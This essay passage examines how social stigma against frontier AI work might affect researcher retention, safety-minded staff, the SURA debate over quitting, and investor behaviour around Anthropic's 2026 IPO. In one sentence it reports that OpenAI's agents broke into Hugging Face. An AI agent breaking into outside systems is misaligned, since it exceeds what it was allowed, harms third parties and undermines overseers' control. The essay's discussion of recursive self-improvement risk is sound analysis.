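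Researchers who changed employers also cited access to computing power. They need chips to test their ideas, so if chips are scarcer than researchers, losing some researchers lets the others run more experiments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even spread over ten years, the yearly amount would be more than 12 times the company's annual staff costs. Much of the capacity will serve customers rather than research, so the comparison exaggerates how much research depends on chips. It still suggests that a shortage of chips or money would be a bigger problem for the company than a moderate rise in pay.

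### When AI does the research

AI systems are starting to do some of the work of AI researchers. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in 2026 to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Axios cites a report that Lilian Weng, who had left OpenAI to co-found a rival, was returning to OpenAI to work on the same goal.

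A simple model shows how this affects the strategy. In the model, progress depends equally on research labor and computing power, rising with the square root of each, and AI can do any task a researcher can. The scenario is that stigma drives out a fifth of the human researchers and nobody replaces them.

| Share of research labor done by AI | Fall in total research labor | Fall in the rate of progress |
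|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% |
| Half | 10% | 5% |
| Nine-tenths | 2% | 1% |

If AI does none of the work, losing a fifth of the staff slows progress by about a ninth. Once AI does nine-tenths of the work, the same loss barely slows progress, and the company could make up for it by running slightly more AI agents.

The second assumption may be wrong. If AI can write code and run experiments but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, those people become a bottleneck. When a researcher who directs a hundred AI agents leaves, the company loses the person who decides what all of them work on. Each departure could then do more harm than it does now, at least until AI can make those decisions too.

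Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work. A threat to resign is most effective while the company still needs the person who makes it, so campaigners who rely on influencing researchers probably have more leverage now than they will in a few years. If campaigners can persuade only a few people, the best ones to approach would be those building the systems meant to replace researchers.

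## Whether stigma drives safety-minded staff out

Some of the researchers whom frontier AI companies would struggle most to replace fear the technology as much as the companies' critics do. Opponents of stigma think it would drive these people out first. Safety-minded staff, who think AI could cause a catastrophe and want to prevent it, already half agree with anyone who calls the work wrong, so disapproval affects them more than it affects colleagues who consider the fears silly. They would leave sooner, and fewer people like them would apply. The company would keep building frontier models with a staff that worries less about the danger.

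This would be a selection effect, in which a pressure that some people feel more than others changes who stays. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave or complain, and those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, although their complaints would have done the most good. Hirschman thought the choice was especially hard when an organization harms everyone, because people who resign still have to live with the harm. An engineer who quits an AI company, for example, would still be exposed to any harm from a superintelligence.

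There is some evidence that conscientious people leave first. In Schneider and colleagues' laboratory job market, scrupulous participants tended to refuse harmful work even when accepting it would have let them reduce the harm. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), seven employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders neglected safety and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune in 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained.

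These people left because they distrusted OpenAI's management, not because outsiders had shamed them into leaving. Their departures show that safety-minded staff are willing to quit, but not that stigma makes them do so. People who leave over safety may also start another frontier AI company, as Anthropic's founders did.

Whether stigma drives out safety-minded staff in particular depends largely on who condemns them. Condemnation from AI safety campaigners affects safety-minded staff most. Joe Carlsmith, for example, had more reason to mind Elmore's "Sellout" than an engineer who had never heard of effective altruism would. The general public backlash Miller forecasts, in which neighbors and landlords turn on AI researchers, would affect everyone at the company, so it would be less selective in whom it drove out.

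### How the mix of staff would change

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are safety-minded. Stigma drives out 30% of the safety-minded staff and 5% of the rest, so 60 safety-minded employees and 40 others leave. Of the 900 who remain, 140 are safety-minded, so their share falls from 20% to 15.6%. If the company replaces the 100 who left and 10 of the new hires are safety-minded, the share falls to 15%. The last two rows of the table show assumptions under which the share would stay the same or rise.

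| What happens | Safety-minded staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stigma | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 30% of safety-minded staff and 5% of the rest leave | 140 | 900 | 15.6% |
| The company replaces them, and 10% of the hires are safety-minded | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| The company replaces them, and 60% of the hires are safety-minded | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Instead, 5% of safety-minded staff and 30% of the rest leave | 190 | 750 | 25.3% |

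Stigma lowers the share of safety-minded staff only if they leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, and they might not. Ashforth and Kreiner's theory of dirty work predicts that people endure disapproval better when they see a nobler purpose in their job, as someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe would. A colleague who came for the prestige could move to a gaming company once that was gone. Nobody has measured the two rates at a frontier AI company, so both sides are guessing at them.

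In a fast-growing company, hiring changes the mix of staff more than departures do. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew 152% in a year. If the company in the example grows to 2,500 people and 10% of its hires are safety-minded, the safety-minded share of staff falls to 14% even without stigma. With the same departures as before, the share falls to 12%. If stigma also halves the safety-minded share of hires to 5%, the share of staff falls to 8.8%.

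So growth lowers the safety-minded share of staff by six percentage points, departures by two, and the change in hiring by about three more. This creates a dilemma for campaigners, because the evidence from weapons laboratories suggested that stigma would work best on students who have not yet taken a job, but in a company growing this fast, deterring safety-minded students also lowers that share more than persuading current employees to quit.

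A fall from 20% to 15% might make no practical difference. If a few executives make every important decision and ignore their staff, as Elmore believes, what the staff think hardly matters. The company may also be able to keep its safety team fully staffed by paying more. But even a small loss could be serious if the people who leave include the head of that team or the only engineers who understand a particular danger.

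The example also leaves out what the 60 people do after they quit. If they help win a legal limit on frontier training, the company's mix of staff matters less.

### What employees have changed from inside

If safety-minded employees can change what a company does, losing them does real harm. In 2026 they seem to have had considerable influence at OpenAI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi 2026) reports that employees helped move the company from opposing regulation and the candidates who supported it toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to make AI companies more transparent and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

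After some OpenAI researchers openly criticized a political group that promotes AI, Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, attributes his decision to the staff.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If that is right, employees have influence partly because they might leave. Stigma could then give the people who stay more influence, since a manager who has just lost two researchers will take a third's complaints more seriously. The departures become a problem when so many safety-minded researchers have left that the company has none left to lose.

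But employees may be taking credit for decisions that executives would have made anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson said internal debate was good, but that the company's policy positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to political hostility and to the attention safety incidents were getting. Since some regulation seemed inevitable, the companies preferred to shape it. Officials in Washington were frustrated that companies opposed some proposals and then supported others, and a source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

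The largest collective action was the July 2026 petition to the US government on pacing the frontier, which more than 1,000 employees backed. This is a problem for critics who want safety-minded people to leave, because a request to slow down is harder to dismiss when it comes from the people doing the work. However, signing was not much of a rebellion at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, since the signers asked for the ability to slow down later and could keep building in the meantime.

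Staff can also use their power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors left. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, so many had a financial reason to want him back. Employee power therefore makes a company safer only if enough employees want a safer company, which is the best reason to care whether stigma drives safety-minded staff out.

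Management can also change the mix of staff. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi took the firings as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. A company has to protect its secrets, and three people are a tiny part of OpenAI's workforce. But other employees may now hesitate to criticize the company or tell outsiders what they have seen, in which case they do less good by staying.

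Anthropic's culture has changed as the company has grown. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its concern for safety as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. The example predicts such a change at a company that grows quickly, even without stigma.

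Anthropic's safety-minded employees now face more disapproval from people they used to consider allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who helped found an organization that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Employees who joined Anthropic because it seemed the most responsible choice have more reason to be bothered by that opinion than those who joined for the equity.

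### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, publicly announced that he was quitting. Hardly anyone outside a small circle of AI safety advocates had heard of him. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), he was good at mathematics from an early age and, while still at school, came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. A former colleague, Will DePue, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Coxon was a "normal researcher". He understood the risks about as well as his peers did and had never been their loudest critic.

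Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and warned that AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds another, with less and less human involvement. According to Yglesias (2026) in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Coxon thought creating a model powerful enough to do this carried a serious chance of human extinction. He also criticized Anthropic's safety practices.

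A flood of internal messages followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Several other employees also endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs.

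Yglesias, a political commentator who has followed AI safety for years, did not think much of the news at first. He writes that he was too familiar with such warnings to see how they would strike other people. The resignation became a national story after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that July. Earlier departures over safety had attracted less attention, so the breach probably helped make people listen to Coxon. Anyone planning to resign to warn the public can't count on similar timing.

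Coxon then joined the campaign against his former employer. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Accounts of the resignation attribute it to his own fear of what the company was building, so it is weak evidence that stigma drives people out. It is better evidence for Elmore's view that quitting helps by spreading the warning. Losing one researcher could hardly slow a company of more than 5,000 people, but his resignation brought the warning to people who had never heard it.

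The response also supports the case for staying. Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon as one anxious employee, but that became much harder once Hubinger, the head of its alignment science, agreed with him. Hubinger's words carried weight because he still worked there. If everyone who shared Coxon's view had quit years earlier, nobody inside could have confirmed it, although it took a resignation to prompt the response.

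### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

Several weeks later, an argument broke out over whether to follow Coxon's example. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has long influenced the AI safety movement, published *Against SURA* on LessWrong. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition, which includes three demands, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. AI companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals will carry on. Countries that take it seriously should restrict AI even if others race ahead. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety or think their company is better than its competitors.

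Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen and thinks many of the futures in which humanity survives involve a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes how the fallback would work.

1. The companies that take safety seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, those companies agree on a pause among themselves.
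3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the careless companies catch up.

Plan C needs safety-minded people inside the leading companies to persuade management to stop at the right moment, and then to do most of the work that follows. Alexander therefore objects to telling them to quit. He argues that SURA ruins this fallback in order to improve the chance of a pause, and that it may not even improve that chance.

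The dispute depends on how likely humanity is to survive without a pause, because resignations can do more harm if that chance is good. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause, and humanity survives 90% of the time with a pause and 50% of the time without one. If resignations lower the 50% to 45%, they have to double the chance of a pause, to 20%, to make up for that. But suppose making a superintelligence safe in a race is so hard that humanity survives only 10% of the time without a pause, and resignations lower that to 9%. Then they only have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 11%.

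Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that this was Alexander's strongest point. He accepted that a pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, but he denied that each person has to work on both, or that what helps one plan usually hurts the other. He thought people who quit and raise the alarm obviously make a difference. He also thought extreme forms of SURA could harm the fallback while reasonable ones probably help it a little, though he admitted he was unsure of that.

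Mowshowitz also puts the burden of proof on those who stay. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that the obvious first response is to stop. Alexander treats the safety-minded employee's job as valuable until someone shows otherwise. Neither can calculate how a single resignation changes the chance of survival, so much of their disagreement is about which presumption to start from.

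In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026), who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defended a version of stopping that Alexander had mostly not addressed. Under his plan, one frontier AI company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments on making models more capable. The company defines the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition with every rival. Its staff move to safety research and products instead of losing their jobs. If the other companies do not also pause, it resumes training.

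A pause removes much of the selection problem because the company keeps its safety-minded staff together and gives them more to do. Individual resignations scatter those staff while training continues. So someone can accept Irving's argument for a pause and still reject the call for employees to quit.

Irving pointed out that companies that promise to stop only if the others do must judge from ambiguous evidence what their rivals are doing and how they will react, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Some people think these promises would be easier to get, but stopping first and watching what happens is simpler. The company that stops first loses some of its lead, though, and a rival may quietly continue. In Grace's game, where each developer does best by copying the other as long as the risk is moderate, the first to stop gains only if the other can see that it has stopped and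 wants to follow.

Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Plan C itself. He wrote that Alexander was careful and well-meaning, but that the plan was essentially the same as openly nationalistic calls for America to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build a dangerous technology quickly so that worse people don't get it first.

Buterin's argument rests on an idea he learned from Alexander's own essays. Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence and propaganda are symmetric because they work just as well for people who are wrong. Racing to build AI is also symmetric. If every group that trusts its own motives follows Plan C, they all race, and each makes the others' fears more reasonable. Buterin said he had only medium confidence in his conclusions. He thinks AI intellectuals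 in the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from seeking broad alliances to relying on a small group of people they trust.

### Which comparison fits

Alexander replied that he had repeatedly ranked a mutual pause first and a pause among the careful companies second. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender alone if both pauses fail. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander compares SURA to asking good soldiers to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or asking a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out just because American politics is dishonest.

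Ben Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens builds a militia to overthrow the government first and then arrest the cartels. Pace asked whether a government that has broken up one of these forces should reward the other. In another, two countries race to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and each plans to use the threat to take power.

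The two sets of comparisons differ in whether the better side's participation is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian soldier holding a trench does not put the whole world at risk, but Pace's second country could destroy humanity by itself. AI is closer to Pace's cases if a careful company could also lose control of a superintelligence, and closer to Alexander's if careful companies face a much smaller risk or can stop in time. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet makes the second possibility less reassuring.

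Economist Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, through closer monitoring during training or delays when something looks risky, and that only a company with a lead can spare them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and closer competition would push everyone to take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Mechanize, an AI company that was hiring engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker promised that his views were independent. His argument holds only if the leaders use their lead for safety. They could instead use it to build a more capable model, and safety-minded staff would be among the few people in a position to object.

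### Organizing instead of quitting

Alexander has since proposed that employees of AI companies organize as labor. This would let them use the power of being hard to replace without first quitting.

In the earlier example, 60 safety-minded employees quit one by one, and the company replaces each of them. If all 200 instead make one demand together and threaten to leave on the same day, the company could lose a fifth of its staff at once. It may then give in without losing anyone, as OpenAI's board did when staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. The demand could also depend on what rivals do. Employees at several companies could insist that all the companies accept the same limit on training, so that none has to limit its training alone.

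Organizing would be difficult, however. Employees have to agree on a demand, and those who hold millions of dollars in shares have a great deal to lose. US law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but its protection is much less certain for those who object to what their company makes. Managers can also break up the channels staff use to organize, as Google did after Project Maven. And as AI does more of the research, a strike by researchers will disrupt a company less.

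Stigma could help or hurt an effort to organize employees. It would make a threat to resign more believable, because employees who feel guilty about their work are more likely to follow through. But it could also persuade the employees most likely to organize others to leave before they had recruited anyone. Campaigners who want an organized workforce would have to treat these employees as possible allies, which is hard to reconcile with Elmore's refusal to be friends with them.

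### Advice to people considering the jobs

The argument over SURA continues an older one about whether safety-minded people should take jobs at frontier AI companies. The careers service 80,000 Hours thinks such a job could be the most useful option for some of its readers, but that some roles may do serious harm, so in its current guide it advises people to look carefully at the particular role.

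The service has narrowed what it advertises. When Raemon asked it in 2024 to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies, Conor Barnes, who ran its job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he no longer trusted the company to put safety first. But he didn't consider a listing an endorsement, and the board would keep advertising OpenAI's jobs in information security and direct safety work, which were a small part of the company's vacancies.

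Limiting the list to safety jobs assumes that safety work can be separated from the rest of the business. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, gives reasons to doubt this. Many safety researchers work on prosaic alignment, improving the behavior of today's kinds of models with methods that may not work on a superintelligence. Companies have to make a model reasonably well-behaved before they can sell it, so this work may speed them up. It may also prevent a small disaster that would have persuaded governments to act. Supporters of the work reply that researchers learn things that could help with later systems, and that the methods could make it safe to use somewhat stronger AI for further safety research.

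Yair Halberstadt thinks this debate should guide independent researchers but is no reason to turn down a safety job at a frontier AI company. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If someone worried about extinction declines a job there, somebody just as capable but unconcerned will take it, and the company will not slow down. The worried person would at least choose research more likely to work on a superintelligence.

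If people able to do good safety research are scarce, though, a refusal does leave a gap. The company might then slow down, as campaigners want, or it might release the same model with less testing. Halberstadt's argument also counts against anyone who expects a boycott of safety jobs to hurt the companies, but it does not address Elmore's main complaint, that people who have or hope to get such jobs stop speaking freely.

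Halberstadt's partial answer is that people should state publicly, before they start, what would make them resign. For example, a researcher might promise to quit if the company released a model that had failed its own safety tests. This makes it harder to keep finding reasons to stay. Resigning also attracts more attention than saying you could have worked at Anthropic but chose not to, especially if several people resign together. Coxon's case supports this, although the Hugging Face breach helped him.

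Other critics think careers advisers have already done damage. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the training program AI Safety Camp, argued in a 2025 post, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, that the safety community had helped build Anthropic, which it now worries about. When the company's founders left OpenAI, prominent figures in the community encouraged engineers to apply to Anthropic, and sympathetic billionaires invested. Ellen points out that some of the founders had worked on scaling up OpenAI's language models. He thinks supporters trusted the founders' good intentions too much and paid too little attention to what they built. Some critics now answer "No" when software engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier AI company.

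In 2023, a post on the forum for effective altruists (EAs) made the opposite plea: *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. There is a practical case for this restraint even if the jobs do harm. People who expect their friends to condemn them may stop asking for advice, or move into a social circle where everyone works in AI. They would then hear fewer doubts about the work and have fewer outside friends to turn to if they wanted to leave.

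But it is hard to condemn a company while excusing everyone who chooses to work there, and Miller thinks that excusing them makes the danger seem unreal. Critics could still judge people by the work they do and by what they are willing to say in public. By that standard, an engineer who speeds up frontier training would deserve more blame than Hubinger, who publicly agreed that his own company had no plan.

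## Investors in frontier AI companies

Miller's forecast depended on investors as well as staff. He expected ethical investors to add AI to the industries they avoid, and others to back away as disgust at AI development spread. This was hard to test on the stock market while most frontier AI companies were private or parts of much larger businesses. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so outsiders can now follow their price.

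### The largest share offering on record

In its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record of about $75 billion in June, and no other company had raised more than $26.5 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that Anthropic had first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. It sold more shares at a higher price despite a nervous market and growing public hostility to AI.

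Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and other investors bought another $26 billion in shares privately, according to Tully's *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (2026). Nvidia planned to buy about $10 billion of that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026).

About 1,200 institutions asked for shares in Anthropic's public offering, and more than half got none, according to 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The banks favored American investors, and most European investors got no shares. European funds exclude companies on ethical grounds more often than American funds do, but if few of them own Anthropic, the reason may be how the banks allocated shares rather than ethical objections.

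Anthropic considered reserving up to 20% of its IPO for individual investors, whom an analyst described as "less sensitive to price" in Dina (2026), *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*. Individuals also don't have to justify their holdings to anyone. On the first day of trading, they were on course to buy and sell $700 million to $800 million in shares, but their purchases were set to exceed their sales by only $50 million to $60 million, so many were probably seeking a quick profit.

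Investors placed nearly $500 billion in orders for Anthropic's IPO. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, cautions that such orders are nonbinding and padded, since investors request more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. But even if only a quarter of the orders were genuine, they would have covered the offering one and a half times.

Anthropic's shares have swung widely since their listing. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) reports that they fell below the $83 offer price on November 24. They closed that day at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). Six days later they closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since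 its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and by December 4 Fortune put them about 45% above the offer price. Moral opinion of AI is unlikely to have worsened and recovered that fast. In *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), Terrats thinks two such weeks are the wrong way to judge the offering.

### Buying after the warning

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. The list of risks takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Most people would need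 well over four hours to read it, and many buyers probably didn't read it.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus was more than a legal precaution, since Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. But investors who did read it could treat it as a formality. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that securities law requires companies to tell buyers what could go wrong, and Shell's warning about divestment was similarly routine.

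Investors can take the danger of AI seriously and still buy shares in the companies developing it. After Coxon's resignation in September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle such a risk. For a selfish investor, the risk of extinction has almost no effect on the price. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it does, an Anthropic share, a government bond and cash are all equally worthless, so the investor compares their value only in the other 90% of futures. Refusing to buy the share also doesn't make the investor safer, unless the refusal changes what Anthropic does.

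A smaller catastrophe would affect the share price, because victims could sue. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $5 trillion in damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining $3.5 trillion. The share price therefore understates the danger to everyone else. Direct Message News similarly complains that investors can buy a share of the gains but nobody can pay to escape the harm.

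Anthropic's share offering is weak evidence that investors think the danger from AI is imaginary, but much stronger evidence that disapproval did not leave the company short of buyers. Some investors may have stayed away on principle, but plenty of others took their place. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if AI had been popular.

The offering also gave Anthropic money directly, unlike trading in existing shares. The company itself sold about 956 million of the shares and received about $79 billion before fees. Campaigners who want to deprive a company of funding therefore have more reason to target an offering than the trading that follows.

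### Who pays for frontier AI

Before going public, Anthropic raised money from private investors, including $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. The investors in that round included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, Nvidia, and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). In May it raised another $65 billion, $15 billion of which large cloud companies had already promised, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*. Including the November sales, the company raised about $200 billion in ten months, and its valuation roughly quadrupled while the public backlash grew.

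Moral pressure would affect these investors differently. Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet sell chips or computing power to AI companies, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. If they withdrew, they would give up a large customer as well as an investment. The sovereign funds answer to the governments of Singapore and Abu Dhabi, which have little reason to listen to American campaigners.

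Venture capital firms look harder to shame, since their business is backing new technology. But much of the money they invest belongs to university endowments, foundations and pension funds. Students could ask their university to invest only in venture funds that avoid frontier AI. The effect would be slow, because investors usually commit money to a venture fund for about ten years. The most successful firms can also easily replace a reluctant university.

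Lenders may be the better target, as they seemed to be in the oil industry, because few institutions can make very large loans. Anthropic had only $6.2 billion in debt at the time of the offering, but its spending plans may require it to borrow much more. Ortutay reports that borrowing had become more expensive, partly because investors feared inflation, a reason unrelated to disapproval of AI.

Campaigners have the least influence over companies that can pay for AI out of their own profits. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, generated $125 billion in cash from its operations in 2024. It spent about $53 billion on buildings and equipment and $62 billion on buying back its own shares. If divestment had pushed down Alphabet's share price that year, the company could have continued its AI research and bought back more shares for the same money, including those its critics sold.

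Alphabet's executives would still care about a fall in the share price, since much of their pay is in shares. And advertising profits offer less protection as AI gets more expensive. Meta, which also has enormous advertising profits, sold $30 billion in bonds in October 2025 to help pay for its expansion. The more these companies borrow, the more they depend on lenders, who could refuse. To reduce the advertising profits, campaigners would have to persuade people to stop using Google or Instagram, or persuade advertisers to leave.

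### Refusing on principle and selling for profit

Investors who exclude technology companies on moral grounds have often objected to the companies' customers. In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel might cause Storebrand to violate international law and human rights. This objection resembles the one Google's staff made to Project Maven, and it would not apply to an AI company that trained dangerous models but sold them only to hospitals. It is unclear whether any fund, university, church or bank has excluded frontier AI companies because it considers frontier training itself wrong.

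Even investors with strict ethical rules hesitate to give up large technology companies. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions by the country's sovereign wealth fund while a commission reviewed the rules. The government had warned that the existing rules could force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their dealings with Israel, and that the fund would then no longer track the world's stock markets. These companies make up a large part of any broad portfolio, so dropping them changes it much more than dropping tobacco does.

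American pension funds have the same difficulty. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'* cites an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research group, that the 25 largest public funds hold $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies. Colorado's fund has 18.7% of its assets in them. Much of this investment is probably automatic, because many funds buy every company in an index such as the S&P 500 in proportion to its size. A company's shares have to trade publicly for a year before it can join the S&P 500. If Anthropic joins, these funds will buy its shares unless someone decides to exclude it.

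The estimate also includes Apple, Tesla and chipmakers, so a fund that dropped only the companies training frontier models would have to sell much less.

A pension fund may also sell AI shares because it has too much money in one industry. Such a fund would sell some of its Apple shares along with some of its Alphabet shares, and might buy both back after a fall. A fund that objected to frontier AI on moral grounds would keep Apple, sell all its Alphabet shares and refuse to buy them back at any price.

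By this test, the sell-off in autumn 2026 was mostly financial. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Anthropic's later rebound also suggests that investors were reacting to prices. But Reuters reported that investors worried about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, as well as about financing and returns on AI spending. Voters' hostility to AI can lower share prices by making investors expect restrictive laws, even if the sellers have no moral objection. Ansar and colleagues expected this indirect effect to harm oil companies more than divestment itself. Nobody has separated the effect of voters' hostility to AI from the other causes of the November fall.

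### Shareholders who stay and complain

Investors can also use their votes, which they lose if they sell. SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, lists in *Artificial Intelligence* its proposals that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle disclose how much revenue their AI brings in and how much they need to earn a competitive return. In October 2026 the group urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone Anthropic's offering, and in November it urged pension funds to be cautious about buying. The offering went ahead nine days after the second appeal, and the banks earned about $550 million in fees.

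SOC acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks, but its proposals are about money and corporate governance. They could still slow AI development. If Amazon had to report that its AI spending was earning a poor return, shareholders who have never worried about superintelligence might demand that it spend less. But if the return were excellent, the report would attract more investors, which would work against campaigners who want less AI.

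Shareholder proposals about AI can attract wide support. In 2024, the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, proposed more openness about the use of AI and won about 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix. But most shareholder proposals are advisory, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that give them more than half the votes. Even if every other Meta shareholder supported a limit on frontier training, Mark Zuckerberg could vote it down.

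### What one percentage point would cost

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If it had to finance all of this at once, each extra percentage point on its cost of capital would cost it about $9 billion a year. That is about 11% of its revenue, which was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, according to The Straits Times. The extra cost would hurt Anthropic because, according to Ortutay, it is unprofitable under standard accounting rules.

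Divestment would probably cost it far less. The table takes the same $895 billion and applies the increases that Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gave in the American example.

| Money that refuses the shares | Rise in cost of capital (percentage points) | Extra cost per year | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 | $40 million | 0.05% |
| 33% | 0.11 | $1.0 billion | 1.2% |
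| 50% | 0.22 | $2.0 billion | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.88 | $7.9 billion | 9.7% |

Anthropic earns $40 million in under five hours. Tully estimates that it gave up roughly $20 billion in a day by pricing its shares below what the market would pay. That is ten times the yearly cost of a boycott by half of all investors.

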